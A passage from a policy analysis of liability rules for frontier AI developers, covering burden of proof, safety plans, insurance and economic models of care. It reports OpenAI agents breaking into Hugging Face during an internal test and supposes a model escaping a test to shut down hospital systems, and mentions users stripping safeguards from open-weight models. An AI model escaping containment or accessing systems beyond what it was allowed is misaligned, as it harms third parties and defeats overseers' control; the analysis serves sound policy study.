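The clause should state that the developer has to prove its defence, because SB 3444 left that unclear. It should also say that producing some evidence is not enough.

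In the water example, the evidence on whether the developer had run the promised test was evenly balanced, so the victims win if the developer has to prove that it took care. If Parliament instead used ControlAI's phrase and presumed carelessness only "in the absence of evidence to the contrary", one engineer's testimony that the team ran the test might be enough to remove the presumption, and the developer would then win.

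The clause should also provide that the victims win if the developer skipped a test and nobody can tell whether it would have revealed the fault. The road cases under section 58 of the Highways Act are divided on this point. The victims should win because the developer chose not to run the test that might have removed the doubt.

### What the plan must achieve

Parliament could base the defence on one of three tests, which lead to different results. The developer would have to prove that it published a plan and followed it, that it had a reasonable plan and followed it, or that it had a plan and took reasonable care.

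| What the developer did | Published and followed a plan | Followed a reasonable plan | Had a plan and took reasonable care |
|---|---|---|---|
| Followed a plan with hardly any tests | Developer wins | Victims win | Victims win |
| Replaced an outdated test in a good plan with a better one, which missed the fault | Victims win | Victims win | Developer wins |
| Followed a good plan but ignored a clear warning that the plan had not anticipated | Developer wins | Developer wins | Victims win |

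The third wording gives the most sensible result in every row. Requiring strict compliance would discourage engineers from improving a test after the plan is published, and excuse them for ignoring dangers its author had not thought of. The third wording is at least as clear as negligence law, though developers would complain of uncertainty, as opponents of SB 1047 did.

If Parliament preferred the second wording, it should at least let developers keep the defence when their breaches had nothing to do with the accident. Suppose a developer published its annual review three weeks late and a user later found an unrelated way around its safeguards. If the defence required perfect compliance, the developer would lose it because of the late review, and the victims would win.

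The clause also needs to specify the period over which a court judges the plan. For example, researchers might publish a new way around a model's safeguards two months after its release, and a criminal might use it four months after that. If the court considers only what the developer knew at release, the developer would win. If the developer must take reasonable care for as long as it runs the model, the victims would probably win, because the developer had four months to respond. The second rule suits hosted models because their developers can change them or switch them off.

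### Who checks the plan

In *Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026), Narayan told MPs that the government "cannot rely solely on the companies" to assess and manage the risks of their own systems. The AI Security Institute, which has more than 100 technical specialists, is the obvious body to examine safety plans. But it is not a regulator, and the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee points out that voluntary cooperation does not guarantee action when a public body and a company assess a model differently.

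The legal effect of a favourable assessment probably matters more than who carries it out. Suppose the Institute spends two weeks checking whether a model can help people make weapons, finds nothing alarming, and approves the developer's plan. The model later adds a harmful dose of chemicals to a water supply. If the approval is conclusive, the developer wins even though nobody tested for that danger. If it is only evidence of care, the victims win unless the developer can show that it took reasonable precautions. Conclusive approval would be especially hard on victims because English courts rarely hold public bodies liable for careless inspections.

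Parliament could also deny the defence to any developer that released a model against the Institute's written advice. That would make the Institute's warnings much harder to ignore, but developers might stop showing it their models, as officials already fear.

A compromise would be to make access a condition of the defence. A developer could still release a model without letting the Institute test it, but would then be liable, without proof of fault, for any critical harm the model caused. This would not create the legal duty that Reynolds rejected. Developers' willingness to cooperate would depend on how much they valued the defence, and a developer confident that such harm was very unlikely might not value it much.

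### What claimants can see

A&O Shearman expects evidence and causation to be central to AI disputes. English courts can sometimes order disclosure of documents before a claim starts. The clause could go further and give seriously injured people a right to the unredacted plan, the test results and any incident reports before they decide whether to sue.

Developers might try to keep damaging documents confidential by asking lawyers to commission them. In Waugh v British Railways Board (1979), a widow wanted the railway's internal report on the collision that had killed her husband. The board replied that it had prepared the report for its lawyers as well as for safety reasons. The House of Lords ordered the board to hand it over because preparing for litigation had not been the report's dominant purpose. Developers would find it even harder to withhold routine safety tests.

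Some test results contain dangerous information. For example, a developer's best evidence might be a report that describes how its model answered questions about making nerve gas. It would be fairer for the clause to let the developer rely only on evidence that the claimants' experts had examined, even though the developer would then lose unless it produced the report. If it could rely on a summary, it might win without anyone checking whether the tests were any good. A court could protect the public by restricting the report to named lawyers and experts. Where disclosure would damage national security, the Justice and Security Act 2013 allows closed hearings, in which a special advocate represents the claimants but generally cannot discuss the secret material with them.

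### Internal use and open weights

OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during an internal test, so a clause limited to released models might not have covered the break-in. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee lists weak controls on internal deployment, training and containment among the ten gaps it identifies.

Suppose a model escapes from a test and shuts down a hospital's computers, a patient dies, and the evidence is evenly balanced on whether the developer contained the test properly. The family wins if the clause covers developing and testing a model, but if it covers only released models, the family has to prove negligence and loses. The defence should have the same scope as the liability. Otherwise, even a careful developer would be strictly liable for its internal tests.

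Open-weight models are difficult because the developer cannot correct a mistake after release. Suppose a developer tests its safeguards thoroughly and publishes the weights, and a year later somebody invents a cheap way to remove the safeguards and uses the model to kill 200 people. A court that asked whether the safeguards were reasonable at the time of release would probably find for the developer.

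The families would have a better chance if the statute required the safety plan to assume that somebody would eventually remove the safeguards. The developer would then have to prove that releasing the model was reasonable even if its safeguards were removed. This test is demanding and could keep some useful models closed. But it seems right for a model that its developer knows could help with mass killing, because people have been removing safeguards from open-weight models for years. The requirement would have less effect on the Chinese developers that publish many of these models, since an English judgment against a company with no assets in the UK may be worth very little.

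### Weak plans

A developer that expects a court to hold it to its safety plan has a reason to promise as little as possible. A minimal plan would protect the developer if the defence required only publishing a plan and following it, but not if the developer had to prove reasonable care, because promising two days of testing in advance does not make two days adequate. A vague plan would also be risky, because a developer that had promised only "appropriate testing" would have to persuade a judge that the testing it did was appropriate, without being able to show that outside experts had approved the details beforehand.

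That reply is less convincing if every developer writes a weak plan. Judges decide what is reasonable partly by looking at what similar companies do, and English courts seldom find a common practice unreasonable. Ministers could therefore set minimum precautions. ControlAI's draft would require ministers to publish evidence for the precautions they chose and review it at least every six months. A developer that fell below the minimum would lose the defence, and one that met it would still have to prove it took reasonable care. But if ministers let the minimum go out of date, developers would cite it as proof they had done enough.

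### Judges without technical expertise

Most judges would need expert help to decide whether a developer had tested a model for long enough, as they already do in cases about surgery, bridges and patents. Experts' duty to the court overrides any duty to the side that pays them. Judges can also appoint an assessor, an independent specialist who helps them understand the evidence. The Technology and Construction Court already hears complicated disputes about software.

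Independent experts on frontier AI would be harder to find than independent surgeons, because many of the people who understand the models best have worked for the few companies that build them. The Institute's staff could advise the court if they had not assessed the model themselves.

The developer would carry the burden of proof, so a judge who was still unsure after hearing the experts would have to decide against it. Some careful developers would therefore lose cases they deserved to win. They could reduce that risk by keeping clear records and paying for outside reviews before release.

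Judges already have to assess developers' precautions in negligence claims, so their lack of expertise is not a good reason to keep negligence instead of the new clause. It is a better argument for strict liability, which would not require that assessment. Immunity for publishing a plan would also avoid the assessment, but it would protect developers with bad plans as well as those with good ones.

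## One accident under each liability rule

Liability rules differ in how much financial reason they give a developer to take care. Shavell's *Liability for accidents* (2008) sets out the simple model that economists usually use to compare them. In it, x is what the developer spends on care, p(x) is the probability of an accident, which falls as x rises, and h is the harm the accident would cause. The expected cost to society is x + p(x)h, and the best level of care minimises this sum. The developer instead minimises its own costs, which are x plus the damages it expects to pay. A rule encourages the right amount of care if the same x minimises both sums.

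Suppose a frontier AI model could cause £10 billion of injury and property damage in a single accident. Its developer can choose between three levels of care before release. All the numbers are invented.

| | Cost of care | Risk of the accident | Expected harm | Total cost to society |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No care | Nothing | 1% | £100 million | £100 million |
| Weak plan | £10 million | 0.8% | £80 million | £90 million |
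| Strong care | £40 million | 0.2% | £20 million | £60 million |

The weak plan is like the invented one that satisfied SB 3444: the developer publishes and follows it, but its tests find very little. Strong care is best for society, since it costs £30 million more than the weak plan and prevents another £60 million of expected harm. We assume that a fully informed court would regard only strong care as reasonable, that nobody disputes the duty of care or causation, and that the law compensates every kind of loss involved.

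### What the developer would choose

If courts always knew how careful the developer had been, negligence and strict liability would both lead it to take strong care. Under strict liability, the developer's costs would be the same as society's. Under negligence, the developer would expect to pay £100 million or £90 million if it took less than strong care, but only £40 million if it took strong care, because it would then owe no damages.

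In practice, victims will often be unable to prove carelessness. This example assumes that when they have to prove it, they succeed 20 per cent of the time against a careless developer and never against a careful one. If the developer has to prove that it took care, the example assumes that a careless developer pays 80 per cent of the time, and that a careful one pays 10 per cent of the time because its records are incomplete or the judge misunderstands them. The next table shows the developer's expected costs in millions of pounds.

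| Rule | No care | Weak plan | Strong care | Developer chooses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Negligence, if courts made no mistakes | 100 | 90 | 40 | Strong care |
| Negligence, if victims prove carelessness 20% of the time | 20 | 26 | 40 | No care |
| Reasonable-care defence that the developer must prove | 80 | 74 | 42 | Strong care |
| Strict liability | 100 | 90 | 60 | Strong care |
| Immunity for any plan the developer publishes and follows | 20 | 10 | 40 | Weak plan |

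Under ordinary negligence, the weak plan costs £10 million and reduces expected damages by only £4 million, so the developer does not adopt it. Strong care would remove all £20 million of expected damages, but it costs £40 million. If the developer has to prove that it took care, strong care reduces its expected damages from £80 million to £2 million, which is well worth the £40 million cost.

The last row assumes that a developer without a plan faces ordinary negligence claims. The weak plan costs £10 million and removes £20 million of expected damages, and the developer gains nothing by spending more. The risk of an accident is 0.8 per cent, compared with 1 per cent under negligence alone, but the victims would receive nothing. An exception for recklessness probably would not change the developer's choice. If victims could prove recklessness 5 per cent of the time, the weak plan would cost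 the developer £14 million in total and would still be the cheapest option.

The result for negligence depends heavily on the assumption that victims can prove carelessness 20 per cent of the time. Strong care becomes the cheapest option once that figure exceeds 40 per cent, so a right to see the developer's test records might achieve as much as a new burden of proof. Doubts about the duty of care weaken the incentive to take care. If there were an even chance that a court would find no duty, the 20 per cent would fall to 10, and taking no care would cost the developer only £10 million.

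In principle, a court could also make up for the claims that fail by increasing the damages in those that succeed. Under Shavell's formula, damages should equal the harm divided by the probability that the injurer has to pay. A developer with a 20 per cent chance of having to pay would therefore owe £50 billion for an accident that caused £10 billion of harm. Few companies could pay that much, even if English courts were willing to award it.

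If the Consumer Protection Act covered hosted AI models, victims would have to prove a defect rather than carelessness. If their chance of proving one were the same whatever care the developer took, strong care would be the developer's cheapest option only if that chance were above 50 per cent. The Law Commission's proposed presumption of defect could therefore affect how carefully developers behave as well as who wins in court.

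#### Strict liability and a reasonable-care defence compared

In the table, strict liability and a reasonable-care defence both lead the developer to take strong care, but only strict liability fully rewards further precautions. Suppose the developer, having taken strong care, could spend £5 million on research that would halve the remaining risk and so prevent £10 million of expected harm. Under strict liability, it does the research. With a reasonable-care defence, it expects to pay in only a tenth of cases, so it skips the research, which would save it only £1 million.

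A court could close that gap only by treating the research as part of reasonable care. Shavell gives research and development as an example of what is hard to include in a negligence standard. This difficulty matters for frontier AI because nobody yet knows how to make the models reliably safe, and some of the most useful precautions have not been invented.

The defence also gives developers a reason to spend money on proving they took care, even when this prevents no accidents. If another £1 million of record-keeping reduced a careful developer's chance of wrongly losing from 10 per cent to 2 per cent, it would save the developer £1.6 million in expected damages. The £1 million is a modest waste compared with the £40 million the developer spends on precautions, and good records have other uses.

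### Protection only for strong care

A legislature might respond to the problem with SB 3444 by giving immunity only to developers whose strong care an independent body has certified. While victims have to prove carelessness, that immunity saves a developer nothing, because a careful developer never loses in court anyway. Strong care costs £40 million with or without a certificate, and taking no care still costs £20 million, so a developer that considered only its own costs would ignore the scheme.

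The immunity becomes valuable if the developer has to prove that it took care. Strong care costs £42 million without a certificate and £40 million with one, so the developer would pay up to £2 million for the certificate, or more if it strongly disliked uncertainty. The new burden of proof accounts for nearly all of the effect on care, since the developer would take strong care even without the certificate. If a legislature offered the immunity before changing the burden of proof, developers would probably change their behaviour little.

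Certifiers can also be too lenient. In this example, the developer would do better to submit a weak plan if the certifier approved more than about 53 per cent of weak plans. California senators worried that certifiers under the original SB 813 would lower their standards to win business, and here a fairly small drop would be enough to make a weak plan the developer's better option.

### A developer that cannot pay

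So far, the developer could pay the full £10 billion. Shavell (1986), in *The Judgment Proof Problem*, showed what happens when it can't. A company with less money than the harm it might cause will treat its own assets as the most it can lose. If the developer has £2 billion, a £10 billion accident costs it no more than a £2 billion one. Its expected costs, again in millions of pounds, become:

| Rule | No care | Weak plan | Strong care |
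|---|---|---|---|
| Negligence, if victims prove carelessness 20% of the time | 4 | 13.2 | 40 |
| Reasonable-care defence that the developer must prove | 16 | 22.8 | 40.4 |
| Strict liability | 20 | 26 | 44 |
| Immunity for any plan the developer publishes and follows | 4 | 10 | 40 |

The developer takes no care under any of these rules. It no longer writes even a weak plan to gain immunity, because the plan would cost more than the damages it would avoid.

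Under strict liability, the developer would choose strong care only if it had more than £5 billion to lose. Shavell found that negligence is less affected by this problem, because proper care lets a company escape liability instead of just making an accident less likely. If courts made no mistakes, the threshold under negligence would be £4 billion. But with the error rates assumed here, the threshold under a reasonable-care defence is about £5.1 billion, slightly worse than under strict liability.

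A statutory cap on damages has the same effect as limited assets. In this example, with a cap of about £1 billion, like the one for a nuclear site, even the richest developer would take no care under strict liability.

#### How much developers have to lose

In *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, Trout (2025) asked which frontier AI developers could survive a $20 billion liability. Trout, who works for a company that insures AI, chose that figure because private insurers seem unable to provide more than about $20 billion of cover to any one company. Alphabet (Google's parent company), Microsoft, Meta and Amazon could easily pay it. Trout thought that many start-ups would go bankrupt, and that the survival of OpenAI and Anthropic would depend on whether investors gave them more money.

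Those estimates are already out of date. Trout valued Anthropic at about $60 billion, whereas Bloomberg's *Global Capitalism Bets It All on AI Future Alarming Voters* (2026) put it at $965 billion. A company can't pay damages directly from its market value, which would fall sharply after a disaster it had caused. Still, the largest developers could probably now pay for a £10 billion accident. For them, the problem arises with larger catastrophes. A developer with £200 billion that risked causing £1 trillion of harm would be in the same position as the one in the table.

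Trout concluded that limited assets are probably not the main reason developers take too little care. Developers are racing for customers, and research into rare catastrophes attracts few of them. Rivals can also benefit from safety research without paying for it. Market pressure works better for faults that annoy customers. A supermarket can stop buying a bad ordering application, but people killed in a crowd were not the developer's customers and could not put the same pressure on it.

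Trout also suspects that founders of young companies are too optimistic. In the economic model, optimism has the same effect as limited assets. If managers believe every risk in the first table is less than half its true size, they take no care, even under strict liability and with unlimited money. More generous damages rules can offset some of this optimism, but only if managers consider the possibility of a lawsuit.

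### Insurance, capital rules and penalties

Compulsory insurance could restore the missing incentive. Suppose the law required the developer with £2 billion to buy £10 billion of cover under strict liability. If the insurer could see how careful the developer was and charged only the expected damages, the premium would be £100 million with no care, £80 million with the weak plan and £20 million with strong care. Adding the cost of care brings the developer's total costs to £100 million, £90 million and £60 million, the same as the costs to society, so it would choose strong care.

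The developer would not buy that policy voluntarily. It has £2 billion of assets, so four-fifths of its premium would cover losses that would otherwise fall on the victims.

Shavell (2005), in *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance*, found that compulsory insurance weakens the incentive to take care if the insurer cannot observe the insured party's precautions. A developer with £8 billion and no insurance would choose strong care under strict liability. If the law required it to insure the full £10 billion at a premium that did not depend on its precautions, it would save money by taking none. The insurer could restore the incentive by making the developer pay the first part of any loss itself, but in this example that part would have to exceed £5 billion.

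Minimum capital rules don't require anyone to observe how much care a developer takes. If the law required every frontier AI developer to hold at least £6 billion, strong care would cost £52 million under strict liability and no care would cost £60 million. But victims would still be £4 billion short after an accident, and the rule would exclude small developers whether or not they were careful. It also depends on managers responding to the size of the potential loss. Trout doubts that the heads of OpenAI and xAI would behave much differently if they had to keep $20 billion in cash.

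A penalty imposed before any harm occurs can be much smaller than damages and still make strong care the cheapest option. If a regulator had an even chance of catching a developer that took less than strong care, and the fine was £80 million, the expected fine would be £40 million. That is enough under every rule in the tables, and a developer with £2 billion could pay the full fine. The $1 million maximum in California's SB 53 is far too low to have this effect, and a developer that followed a weak plan would not be breaking that law. SB 1047 would have allowed large enough penalties, but only after harm or an imminent threat to public safety.

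The regulator would have to tell strong care from weak care, which is as hard for a regulator as for a judge. But the regulator could do so while the developer could still fix the AI model.

#### The Texas oil wells

The best evidence on compulsory insurance comes from small oil companies, which could often avoid pollution clean-up costs by going bankrupt. In 2001 Texas made them insure against damage that exceeded their own assets. *Drilling Like There's No Tomorrow* (Boomhower, 2019) used the state's records to compare what happened to small and large producers. The American Economic Association's *Risky business* (2019) reports that after the change, small companies broke water protection rules noticeably less often, while large companies' behaviour hardly changed. This is what the economic model predicts, since large companies could already afford to pay.

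The improvement happened partly because the small producers with the worst records closed, and larger, cleaner ones took over most of their production. The same could happen in AI, which would make the remaining companies safer but give each of them more market power.

Insurers could assess a driller from its past violations, but they have no comparable record for frontier AI developers. Large companies may also find ways around such rules. The Ford School of Public Policy's *Large, profitable oil and gas companies pass environmental risks* (2026) describes research in four states which found that large producers transfer low-value wells to smaller, less profitable companies, and that these transfers are associated with greater environmental risk. A developer might similarly put its most dangerous AI model in a subsidiary with few assets, unless the statute also made the parent company liable.

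#### AI insurance in 2026

Many insurers are moving to exclude AI from their policies. *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* (2026), from the Washington think tank CSIS, reports that more than 60 American insurers applied to do so this year, and that state regulators had approved over 80 per cent of the requests. Lucas (2026), in *Why your clients probably aren't covered for AI*, warns that the exclusions are spreading through general and professional liability policies and that most businesses have not checked theirs. A deployer such as the water company might therefore have no cover either.

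Leung, Zhang and colleagues (2026) compared 55 types of AI threat with 26 insurance products, extensions and exclusions. They sorted the losses into four groups: losses that insurers expressly cover, losses that older policies may cover without mentioning AI, losses that insurers now exclude, and losses outside ordinary private insurance. Critical harm would often fall into the last two groups. According to Trout, existing policies almost certainly exclude war-like acts, radiological harm and the failure of critical infrastructure.

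Specialist insurers sell AI cover, and some ask how the customer manages its AI before agreeing to insure it. But CSIS puts their limits at $25 million to $50 million per customer. Semafor reported in October 2025 that accounts of OpenAI's cover conflicted. The highest figure was $300 million, which would pay for roughly 2 per cent of the £10 billion accident. Anthropic's insurance did not fully cover its $1.5 billion copyright settlement, and the company warns in its stock market filing that a catastrophe could exceed what insurers can provide (Sellers, 2026, *Anthropic’s IPO filing admits a worst-case AI disaster could be too big*).

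CSIS thinks the most basic problem is that insurers cannot tell which AI models their customers use or whether the promised safeguards exist. Shavell found that compulsory insurance can do harm under this condition.

Researchers disagree about whether insurers will make AI safer. Daniel Schwarcz and Josephine Wolff argue that insurers are unlikely to set prices in a way that rewards safety. Cyber insurance supports their view, since that market took about 20 years to mature and never developed a reliable way to check customers' security. LawAI has published a reply to Schwarcz and Wolff. GovAI's *Underwriting the Agent Economy* is more hopeful and predicts policies worth billions by 2030, but only if the industry coordinates.

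Trout proposes that the law require developers to insure only against catastrophes, preferably through one specialist insurer that they own together. Each developer would have a reason to watch the others, because they would all pay for the worst one's mistakes. They might also agree to hold one another to lax standards, so someone outside the industry would need to check the standards the insurer sets. Requiring insurance before such an insurer exists would be premature, because no British developer could currently buy £10 billion of AI cover.

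### Evidence from hospitals, workplaces and data breaches

Nobody has tested these rules on frontier AI developers. The closest evidence comes from fields where legislatures have protected defendants that follow a standard, or made defendants harder to sue.

#### Doctors who follow guidelines

Some American reformers want to protect doctors from malpractice claims if they followed an approved clinical guideline. In *Greatest impact of safe harbor rule may be to improve patient safety*, Kachalia and colleagues (2014) examined closed claims from Oregon from 2002 to 2009 to assess how each would have ended under such a rule. The rule would hardly ever have helped the doctor. Becker's ASC's *Medical Malpractice Safe Harbor Better for Patient Safety Than Physician Liability* reports that the doctor would have done better in only 1 per cent of claims, and Healthcare Dive puts the number at three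 of 970 claims.

One reason is that guidelines cover few of the decisions that patients sue over. Approved safety tests for AI could have the same weakness if they did not cover the kind of accident that happened.

The researchers thought that the rule might help patients more than doctors, by encouraging doctors to follow good guidelines. That is plausible, but a study of old claims can't show how doctors would have behaved under a different rule. The main finding also makes it less likely, because a protection that almost never changes the result of a claim gives a well-informed doctor little reason to act differently. Doctors who overestimate the protection might still respond to it.

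#### Immunity in military hospitals

Frakes and Gruber (2019), in *Defensive Medicine*, studied an actual immunity from liability. Active-duty American service members could not sue over treatment in military hospitals, but their families could, and so could service members treated in civilian hospitals. They compared these groups and, because patients' choice of hospital could distort the comparison, also used the closure of military hospitals, which forced patients to go elsewhere. Immunity reduced spending on hospital stays by about 5 per cent and had no measurable effect on patients' health.

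This is evidence that the threat of lawsuits had led doctors to order some tests and treatments that did little good. Developers could cite it in favour of immunity. But immunity does not always reduce treatment. Frakes and Gruber's *Defensive Medicine and Obstetric Practices* (2020) found that immunity increased caesareans, again without measurable harm.

We can't infer much about the £10 billion accident from either result. Doctors meet their patients, have professional reputations to protect and can lose their licences, so they have strong reasons to take care even if nobody can sue. Frontier AI developers are not licensed. The studies also measured common outcomes in large numbers of patients. If a developer's risk of causing a disaster rose from 0.2 per cent to 1 per cent, several years could easily pass without anybody noticing a difference.

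#### British employers after 2013

Before October 2013, an injured worker in Britain could often win damages by proving that the employer had broken a safety regulation, and some of these regulations imposed strict liability. In Stark v Post Office (2000), part of a postman's bicycle brake snapped and he was thrown over the handlebars. No reasonable inspection would have found the fault, but the Court of Appeal held the Post Office liable because the regulations required work equipment to be in good repair.

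Section 69 of the Enterprise and Regulatory Reform Act 2013 removed most such claims. Barnard (2015), in *The effect of ERRA on personal injury claims*, describes the change as largely abolishing strict liability for breaches of safety regulations. This is almost the reverse of making AI developers strictly liable, so if liability rules strongly and immediately affected care, workplaces should have become more dangerous after the change.

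The figures for deaths show no obvious sign of that. About 150 workers died in accidents in Great Britain in the year to March 2013, and about 140 in the year to March 2015. This is weak evidence, because the number varies from year to year and had been falling for decades, and no British employers remained under the old rule for comparison. In 2013 Parliament also changed how claimants' lawyers are paid, which makes the number of claims hard to interpret.

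Employers still have other reasons to be careful. *Employers’ Liability and the Enterprise and Regulatory Reform Act 2013* (Valentine, 2014) points out that the regulations remain in force. Inspectors can prosecute employers that break them, workers can cite them as evidence of what a careful employer would do, and most employers must still carry liability insurance. The reform suggests that a change in civil liability may not matter much where a regulator already enforces detailed standards. Frontier AI developers in the UK face no comparable regulator, so a change in their liability could matter more.

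#### Companies with good cybersecurity

Ohio passed a law in 2018 that resembles a safety-plan defence more closely than any of these. A company sued in tort over a data breach has a defence if it proves that its security programme met a recognised standard (Wilson Elser, *States enact safe harbor laws that provide affirmative defenses*). By October 2025, six states had laws protecting companies with good security programmes, according to Risk & Insurance's *Cybersecurity Safe Harbor Laws Expand Across Six States, Offering Legal Protection* (2025). Ohio requires a company to "comply" with its programme, while Utah requires only reasonable compliance, according to the law firm Quinn Emanuel. Connecticut's law protects companies only from punitive damages.

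No good study appears to have measured whether these laws made companies more secure. The effect would be hard to measure because a company that adopts a recognised standard may already have been more careful than its competitors, and large companies use the same systems in every state. The number of reported breaches is also a poor measure, since better security teams discover more of them.

The economic model gives some reason to doubt that the defence leads companies to spend more on security. People whose data has leaked still have to prove carelessness, causation and loss, so many companies can expect to pay little even without the defence and would not spend much on security just to obtain it. The laws may still help a company that already has good security and wants to end a lawsuit early.

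### The rules side by side

The table applies the invented figures to each rule. The third column shows what lets the developer avoid paying, and the last two show the care it would choose if it could pay the full £10 billion and if it had only £2 billion.

| Rule | Who has to prove what | What protects the developer | Care if it can pay £10 billion | Care if it has £2 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
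| English negligence law, with the safety plan as evidence | Victims: carelessness | Reasonable care, or a lack of evidence | None | None |
| Consumer Protection Act, if it covered hosted AI models | Victims: a defect | A safe enough product, or an undiscoverable defect | Strong if victims usually succeed | None |
| SB 3444 | Developer, probably: it published and followed a plan | Almost any plan, unless the developer was reckless | Weak plan | None |
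| Negligence, with immunity for certified strong care | Victims: carelessness, unless the developer proves certification | Reasonable care, a lack of evidence, or a certificate | None | None |
| Reasonable-care defence | Developer: it took care | Reasonable care that it can prove | Strong | None |
| ARCH Act (strict liability) | Victims: causation only | Nothing | Strong | None |
| Strict liability with £10 billion of compulsory insurance, priced according to care | Victims: causation only | Nothing, but the insurer pays | Strong | Strong |
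| Any of these rules, plus an even chance of an £80 million fine for less than strong care | Regulator: care was not strong | Strong care | Strong | Strong |
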